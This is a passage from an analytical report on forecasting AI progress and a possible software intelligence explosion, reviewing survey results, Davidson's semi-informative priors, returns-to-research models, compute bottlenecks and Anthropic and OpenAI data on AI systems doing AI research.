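If half the researchers would have made 75% of the progress, λ is about 0.4. This is very close to the estimates from the chess program Stockfish and from windfall medical grants. The true λ would be somewhat higher, because a field that advances more slowly has more easy ideas left at the end of the decade.

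This agreement is unreliable, because the answers about hardware and algorithms can both be right only if better hardware and better algorithms depend heavily on each other. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in hardware costs is a little over half of a 20-fold fall. If progress rose in proportion to the logarithm of hardware and nothing else mattered, a 5-fold fall instead of a 20-fold one would have reduced progress by about 46%, but respondents' median answer was 60%. The answer for algorithms likewise implies that algorithms were responsible for all the progress.

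In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question with a larger group, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Hardware costs again came out as the most important input, and researcher effort and algorithms as the least important. Grace and her co-authors saw far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect some people misunderstood the question.

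In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), about half of the participants (51.2%) thought unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress. The rest expected less than a doubling, which makes sense only if people or ideas would soon become the constraint.

### The logarithmic rule

These surveys assume that specialists can judge how hard the remaining problem is. *Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) offers simple models for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten.

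In an essay on the same subject, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, and that researchers solve it as soon as their total effort reaches that amount. They know only that the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, and they consider every power of ten in that range equally likely. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the range covers six powers of ten, doubling the total effort adds log 2 / log 1,000,000, or about 5 percentage points. The gain is the same whether effort goes from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or from one million to two million. A field whose total effort grows by 11% a year doubles it every 6.6 years and gains about three quarters of a point each year. With a constant staff, each doubling takes as long as the field's entire history so far, so the yearly chance keeps shrinking.

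The chance that the next doubling brings success rises as earlier ones fail. If researchers have worked through three of the six powers of ten without success, the chance is 10%, and after five it is 30%. It rises only because the forecaster has assumed a maximum difficulty, so each failure leaves a shorter range of possibilities. Under a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum, the chance stays the same however many doublings have failed.

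Cotton-Barratt calls the even spread a crude approximation and mentions cases where it fails. If part of the job is routine work of known size, success is impossible until someone has done that part. If a slow but certain method exists, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches the amount that method requires.

The rule also treats every failure as evidence about the problem. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher choosing among approaches of unknown quality, so a failure may mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad. Sceptics about language models would say that AI forecasts need this distinction, because years spent on an unsuitable approach provide little evidence of how hard the right one is.

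A second essay by Cotton-Barratt extends the rule from one problem to a whole field. He assumes that the field has many problems whose difficulties span several powers of ten, that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems worth a similar amount, but solving them takes ten times as much effort as solving those in the range below. Every doubling of total effort therefore yields roughly the same benefit.

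The result does not depend much on how researchers choose their problems. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. The logarithmic rule predicts that an extra unit of effort achieves a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. If researchers divide their time equally among all unsolved problems, the extra unit achieves about a quarter as much. But the rule does not cover the case many people have in mind for AI, where one discovery matters more than everything else in the field.

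### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is the most thorough forecast of this kind. Davidson estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To make the estimate, he asks what probability someone should assign if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only the yearly figures for researchers and compute and that nobody had yet built AGI.

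Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. With one adjustment, the rule gives a simple formula. If the first trial had a chance of 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next k trials is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's own version has N = 2. With 64 years of failure by 2020, it gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which was unreasonably high.

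Davidson therefore chooses N by looking at other ambitious projects. He lists 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and considers how often a serious field reaches one of its central aims. His central choice is N = 300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century. The formula then gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. He considers values of N from 100 to 1,000 plausible, which gives a range from about 9% down to 1.5%. Past failures affect the result much less than the choice of N does, because 64 failures are weak evidence against a project that a forecaster already expected to take centuries.

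Counting calendar years doesn't account for how many people are working, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. This builds in diminishing returns, since each trial takes more work than the last. He treats the 4.3% yearly growth of American research effort as the normal pace. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, and at that rate one year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 failures become about 159, the 16 remaining years become about 40, and the formula gives a probability of 8%.

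For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the size of the largest training run. Davidson converts compute into researcher-years using OpenAI's finding that better software reduced the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of total researcher-years. This gives a probability of 7% by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

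He also tries the logarithmic rule. He gives an 80% chance that the compute needed lies between 10^21 arithmetic operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and 10^41, a rough estimate of the operations performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. This gives a probability of 15% or 29% by 2036, depending on which of the same two budgets he uses. His central figure for compute averages these results with two others based on biology.

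| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate for AGI by 2036 is 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible, and he gives 20% for AGI by 2100. These figures include a small initial chance that AGI is impossible.

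### The version with several steps

A single successful trial is an odd way to model the arrival of AGI, so Davidson tries a version in which researchers must reach several independent goals, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Each goal has its own chance of success, and the chance of AGI is the product of those chances.

Surprisingly, assuming that AGI requires reaching more goals slightly raises its estimated probability by 2036. With N = 300, the estimate is 4.2% for one goal, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. Davidson keeps the chance of success within the first century at 25% however many goals there are. Reaching several goals in the early years would take a lot of luck, so more of the 25% falls later in that century, in the period that includes 2036.

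The result also depends on not knowing how many goals researchers had reached by 2020. With two goals, the formula gives each a 39% chance of completion by then. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 8.9% if we knew that researchers had reached exactly one goal, and 0.8% if we knew that they had reached neither.

Davidson also analysed goals that researchers must reach in a fixed order. After a few decades, the yearly chance of AGI was within a factor of two of the chance in the simple version, because the model allows that only one step may remain. A forecaster who is sure that three hard breakthroughs are missing should use the much lower odds for sequences whose remaining steps are known.

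### Davidson's forecast in late 2026

A low probability for 2036 cannot be shown wrong by 2026, but some of the assumptions behind it already have been. Davidson's cautious scenario had the largest training run growing about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of training compute at 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown 2,200-fold by about 2025 and would reach the 2.2-million-fold increase in his generous scenario around 2030.

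The next table repeats his calculations with late 2026 as the starting point, assuming that compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2020 and that no system has yet met his definition of AGI. The last two columns use different growth rates for compute after that date.

| Method | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | As of late 2026, compute growing 4.5-fold a year | As of late 2026, compute growing 2.5-fold a year |
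|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, N = 300 | 4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Compute converted into research | 7–13% | 12% | 8% |
| Compute needed spread evenly up to evolution's | 15–29% | 35% | 21% |

The calendar-year figure falls mainly because only ten years remain. It would be the same if AI had not improved since 2020. Davidson acknowledges that his method excludes evidence about how close AI is to the goal and how quickly it is getting there, and that some people consider this the most important evidence we have. By now it surely is. His estimate was a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing about AI systems, but anyone who still quotes 8% as a forecast has not updated it on that evidence.

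Forecasters who use that evidence give much earlier dates. Epoch AI noted in its review of forecasts that people's overall judgments tended to put AGI sooner than any of the formal models. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. For automating every occupation, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, so the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even that later forecast is more optimistic than the one from Davidson's method, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

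### If compute grows more slowly

Because compute has grown so rapidly, its growth also has more room to slow down. The largest training runs grew roughly tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018, and the participants in *Forecasting Transformative AI* gave a better than 75% chance that this trend would continue for another decade. Growth of 4.5-fold a year is already well short of that rate.

Even 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute soon becomes expensive. Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall by about a quarter each year. If so, and if training runs do not get longer, spending on the largest run must rise about 3.4-fold a year, from $1 billion to about $440 billion in five years. The guess in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that training compute will grow by an average of 2.5-fold a year over the next decade, which would raise spending to about $23 billion over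 the same five years.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill and colleagues estimate what such a change would do to AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half of the time. They assume that its growth rate stays proportional to the growth rate of compute:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

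If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would double about every ten months. Whitfill and his co-authors base their own forecast on OpenAI's projected spending on compute up to 2030 and assume that growth then continues at the final year's rate.

A slowdown in compute growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months for two years, after which compute growth halves and each doubling takes a year. A milestone four doublings away arrives on schedule. One that is six doublings away takes four years instead of three, and one that is ten doublings away takes eight instead of five. The delays are also longer if the system must succeed 80% of the time, because it reaches each milestone later, so more of the growth happens at the slower rate.

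The idea production function gives a rough check on the assumption of strict proportionality. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If the growth rate of compute halved while hiring continued, their estimate of r implies that software efficiency would eventually grow at 0.69 a year instead of 1.1. With the slower growth of training compute included, total progress would slow by about 44%, close to the 50% that strict proportionality gives.

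But software progress would slow gradually, because the company would still have the researchers and chips it had already acquired. With λ = 0.4, the growth rate of software would take about 1.7 years to fall halfway to its new level. A forecast that applies the full slowdown immediately therefore underestimates progress in the first few years.

Continued hiring is also a generous assumption. If staff grew 2.3-fold a year for a decade, a company with 1,000 researchers would end up with more than four million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that the number of human researchers will grow by only 4% a year. If compute growth halved and the company stopped hiring, the eventual slowdown would be about 56%. If research effort of every kind stopped growing, software growth would halve in a little over two years at λ = 0.4, according to the formula for frozen effort.

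Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also take the possibility seriously, because progress in algorithms has so far depended on growing compute, and shortages of electricity or capital, or slow economic growth, could limit that growth. An exact year is much harder to defend than the general expectation, because OpenAI's spending projections are plans that the company could exceed or fall short of.

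Revenue from AI may fund further growth in compute. In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI systems raise economic output, and the extra output finances more chips and data. For this to continue, a company's revenue would have to grow nearly as fast as its spending, which becomes harder once a single training run costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* responds to this worry by counting AI systems as researchers. Its lower guess is that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 12-fold a year, about 300 times as fast as the human workforce. It argues that even if AI progress became a hundred times slower, the combined research effort of people and AI systems would still grow far faster than it has in the past. This applies only to research that AI systems can take over from people, and the total doesn't account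 for experiments that have to wait for chips.

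## Forecasts in which AI systems do the research

When people do all the research, progress fades once their number stops growing, whatever the value of r. If AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets a company run more of them on the same chips, so progress itself increases research effort. The forecast then depends on whether effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

### Why r has to be above 1

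Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the feedback with an example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two systems need three months to write the next six papers, and four systems then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows because the work triples with each doubling while the number of systems only doubles.

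If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite, so the example has to break down before then.

The idea production function gives the same result in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their effective number is proportional to A. Then I^λ is proportional to A^λ, and the equation becomes

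growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls toward zero. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the example with papers, λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

The weakest assumption is that the number of researchers is proportional to A, because most estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently a system can be trained, not how efficiently it runs. Chan and colleagues also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, and admit that this may be wrong.

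### Ten times faster in 17 months?

To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate then rises by 31% with every doubling of A, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves training efficiency. Growth becomes ten times as fast as it is today after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

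With the same figures, the equations give infinitely good software only about two months later. Chan and his co-authors accept that the equations fail at such extremes. They present the tenfold speed-up as what would happen if r stayed constant and nothing else interfered.

The 17-month figure depends on both r and λ. It uses a λ of 1.40, far above the value of about 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish and the studies of research grants. The second row of the table keeps r the same but uses the lower λ. The third row uses the r of 0.825 from Stockfish and sets β to 1.

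| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 93% | 4.5 years | about a billionfold |
| 0.825 | 1 | 0.825 | 113% | never | – |

With the lower λ, progress still accelerates, but software has to become about a billion times better before the pace rises tenfold, and it may reach its limits before then. In the third case, each doubling takes about 13% longer than the last, so a thousandfold improvement takes about seven years, compared with just under four years if the pace were steady.

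These calculations start from today's pace, but full automation could also suddenly increase research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

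That number assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that the company diverts all of these chips to research. Forethought points out that the first systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

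A jump in effort can make progress very fast even if r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after automation begins takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. Forethought compares this gain with the recent yearly improvement in AI from software and hardware together, but the gain in the example would come when AI systems could already do all AI research.

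### The forecasting models

Early forecasts of an intelligence explosion relied on little data. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky used evidence such as chess programs and human evolution to argue that the explosion might take anywhere from seconds to years. Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that days or weeks were plausible. In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy that included partial automation, hardware research and growing spending on chips. Later models tend to cover one part of this system in more detail.

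Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which society divides its investment among chips, hardware research, software research and everything else. Hardware and software each have their own idea production function, with investment as the measure of research effort. Software advances improve all chips already in use, while hardware advances improve only new ones. More compute lets AI systems take over more tasks, which raises economic output and pays for more investment.

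In GATE, AI speeds up research by making society richer and further investment more attractive, not by adding AI researchers directly. This makes the model more useful for studying the whole economy than for forecasting what happens when one company automates its own research. Epoch AI also notes that GATE leaves out data shortages and technological progress unrelated to AI. Users can change its assumptions on a website, so it produces a range of scenarios instead of a single forecast.

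Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, concentrates on software. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The compute available for research then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The simulation draws its main assumptions at random from these ranges:

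| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r for research labour alone | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ for research labour alone | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. It thinks thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically different approach to AI.

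The 60% figure comes more from the initial speed-up than from later acceleration. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r soon falls below 1 as software improves. Even without further acceleration, an eightfold speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in one year. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this would count as four years of overall AI progress.

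The evidence for the eightfold figure is thin. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated that overall AI progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, which Forethought converts into a factor of about 10 for software. A simple economic calculation gives a factor of 15, which is 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers multiplied by 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because less capable AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

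The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the model uses the same basic equation as the two Forethought reports. Forethought's simulation gives a roughly 20% chance that progress would be even faster than in the median forecast of *AI 2027*.

### Linking software to hardware

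Most of these software models hold the number and quality of chips constant. In reality, AI systems could also design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research in both fields and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency. Each doubling of research effort then eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, with the r for software, and chip efficiency by 2^r, with the r for chips. Together they more than double the number of researchers if

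r for software + r for chips > 1

With the r of about 5 that Bloom and his co-authors found for chips, this condition holds even if r for software is far below 1. But the calculation ignores delays. AI researchers can start using better software almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The combined loop could therefore accelerate but still be slow for the first several years.

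Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study such linked fields in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, without assuming that AI can do every task. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks hold back progress. The result gives the conditions under which research labour would become infinite in a finite time, but not how soon automation will meet them.

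### Are other fields a guide to future returns?

All these forecasts need an r for the time when AI takes over research, but the available estimates describe the past. Forethought starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it in five steps:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after initial training | 4 |
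| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer move to ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

In the last step of its analysis, Forethought observes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and suggests that software may gradually become more like the average field.

The observation is correct for most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured, but a difference between fields doesn't show that r falls over time within a field. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, with an average r of about 5. Nintil's figures for the later part of that period imply an r of about 3.3. r may therefore have declined, but the two estimates count different companies, and 3.3 is still far above the 0.29 for the American economy. Maturity doesn't predict r well in software either, since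 Stockfish has an estimated r of about 0.8 and SAT solvers, which are older, have an estimated r of about 3.5. An average r across fields would also mean little, because r depends on the unit used to measure each field's output.

A different comparison would raise the estimate for AI. In its earlier report, Forethought divided the typical improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. However, the 28% is Sherry and Thompson's median for problems with a billion items. Their medians give an r of about 2 for problems with a million items and less than 1 for problems with a thousand. The number of programmers is also a poor measure of how many people invent algorithms, and Forethought warns readers not to rely on the result.

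Forethought reduces r from 1.7 to 1.2 without using a number from any other field. It assumes that software can improve by about 10 powers of ten before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by an equal amount with each power of ten, reaching zero at the limits. Three powers of ten of progress by 2030 would therefore reduce r by 30%. If the limits were only 6 powers of ten away, r would fall to 0.85, and progress would slow down after automation. If they were 16 away, r would be about 1.4. Forethought considers both distances plausible, so whether r is above 1 depends on a guess about the limits.

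One of Forethought's alternative simulations models the gradual automation of research, which makes this reduction unnecessary, so its median r is 1.7. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, but the chance of ten years' progress rises from 17% to 32%. Some of that increase comes from other changes to the simulation, including more distant limits. Comparisons with other fields therefore matter mainly for the most extreme scenarios. They are a good reason to expect returns to fall eventually, but forecasters can't use them to calculate how far returns will have fallen by the time AI takes over the research.

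### Experiments need compute

A million AI researchers would still have to share the chips on which they run experiments. How much this slows them depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives a separate condition for each case:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an intelligence explosion with fixed chips |
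|---|---|
| Above 1: labour replaces compute easily | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research effort is above 1 |
| Below 1: labour replaces compute poorly | β is below 0 |

The last condition is very hard to meet, since progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

Whitfill and Wu, who derived these conditions, tried to measure the elasticity with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and labor replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 2.58. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries. The estimate is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but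 statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase research output.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that each company could always run the same number of the largest experiments, an assumption that could badly distort the second estimate.

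Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size. But Chan and colleagues note that the same improvement makes the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, researchers can't run more of them.

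A better reply is that experiments may not have to keep up. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems doing research could also find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage like this speeds up research only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

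*AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of their compute, and they estimated about 40%. If the same relationship held at every scale, the rate of progress would scale with compute to the power of only about 0.2. That suggests a mild bottleneck, but the estimate is an opinion about a modest change, and the forecasts involve a change hundreds of times as large. The compute objection remains the strongest reason to doubt that an r above 1 would be enough.

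### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace one good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, tasks that machines can't do limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also list human labour as a possible bottleneck.

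*Efficiency vs Capability* builds this into a model that separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done per unit of compute. Capability limits how much AI can raise total research output, and efficiency is needed to get near that limit. With the paper's elasticity of 0.61, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, or about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them.

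In this model, AI never completely automates the last few tasks, but progress can keep accelerating if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough. The paper therefore requires an r above 1 for capability as well as for efficiency. It estimates r for capability by combining the growth of AI's time horizon with data on how long various tasks take people.

The central estimate of r is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower r in 80% of the simulations, so on these figures slow gains in efficiency are a bigger obstacle than hard tasks.

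This answers the objection only if the tasks behind the time horizon resemble the hardest parts of research. Those tasks are mostly software and research problems with measured completion times, and choosing which problem to work on may be much harder to automate. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the 49% isn't an overall probability of an intelligence explosion.

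### How far software can improve

r cannot stay above 1 forever, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of an expert. Forecasters disagree about how far away the limit is. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. Forethought itself expects an improvement of at least several powers of ten, using the human brain as the starting point for its estimate.

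A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. Forethought guesses that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28, so matching the brain's efficiency would be an improvement of four powers of ten, or two to six with a margin for error. Forethought also lists reasons AI could learn more efficiently than the brain. People learn from little data, and an expert spends only part of those 30 years on relevant material. The brain also has slow connections and can't copy what it has learned to another brain. Forethought multiplies its guesses for the gains from these and other differences, lowers the upper end because some may overlap, and estimates a further improvement of four to ten powers of ten.

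The brain is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. The second part is far more speculative, because it multiplies several guesses about a machine that nobody knows how to build. Forethought acknowledges that such gains would be much larger than any on record. The largest it found was a hundredfold improvement, over three years, in the efficiency of training a system that matches GPT-2.

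Progress could also slow well before any limit because large training runs take three months or more. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of building more capable systems. A 30-fold gain would let them cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain for capability. Forethought's results barely changed when it required training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. But that version puts no lower bound on training time, so it does not address Ord's argument that each round of improvement has a minimum length.

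### What better data could settle

Most of the numbers in these forecasts are partly guesses, so forecasters usually replace each guess with a range and run thousands of simulations. If the ranges are right, the results show how uncertain the forecast is, but the ranges are guesses too. Forethought says readers should take at most one significant figure of its results seriously.

Simulations are more useful for showing which uncertain input matters most. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of about ten.

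Better measurements would improve these forecasts more than another forecasting model would, but outsiders can't make most of them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. To estimate r, researchers would also need to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

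## What AI laboratories' own records show

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. This allows a first, partial test of the forecasts. If research effort rose steeply, progress should have sped up, though by how much depends on λ and on how productive an hour of AI labour is. Almost all the figures on AI labour come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also chose what to count.

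### The growth of AI research labour

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code in May 2026. This figure excludes scripts and experiments. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision).

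Claude could write a high share of the code without replacing that much human work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers typed a fifth of that code themselves, they typed 1.6 times their old output, so they could have been typing as much as ever while Claude added the rest. Anthropic describes engineers who mostly direct and review, but we can't infer that from the percentage alone.

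Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as coding. It rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

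Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Such records can show who did the work, but they provide little evidence of whether it improved the next model. The 26% figure also doesn't translate directly into research effort. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now took none, the same staff could do about 35% more work. Supervision takes time, so the gain from those tasks would be smaller, but help at AL3 would add to the total gain.

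In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI systems for research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, the company's coding agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The paper counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure.

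However, an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

### Did progress speed up?

The research group Epoch AI combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is a common measure of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The non-profit METR measures AI's time horizon, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

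Progress accelerated, but too early for AI research labour to be the main cause. Claude Code appeared ten months after the first of these changes, when AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Anthropic notes that the time horizon now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, but that comparison doesn't isolate the months in which agents took over much of the work either.

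The most striking sign of a further speed-up in 2026 was the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether the jump will last. The model may belong to a new class of larger models, in which case the pace could drop back once compute returns to its trend. Anthropic may also have tuned it more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch AI uses. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though according to the post, his conversion may contain errors.

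Chan and colleagues call the progress of the last few years "rapid but largely steady". They conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

A modest acceleration in a laboratory's research would be hard to detect from the score of its next model. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's publicly released models gained roughly one point a month on Epoch AI's scale. If a laboratory worked 30% faster for six months, its next model would score about two points higher than it otherwise would have. That is much less than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores for many models together are more precise, but a speed-up of this size could still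 go unnoticed for a long time.

### More activity than finished research

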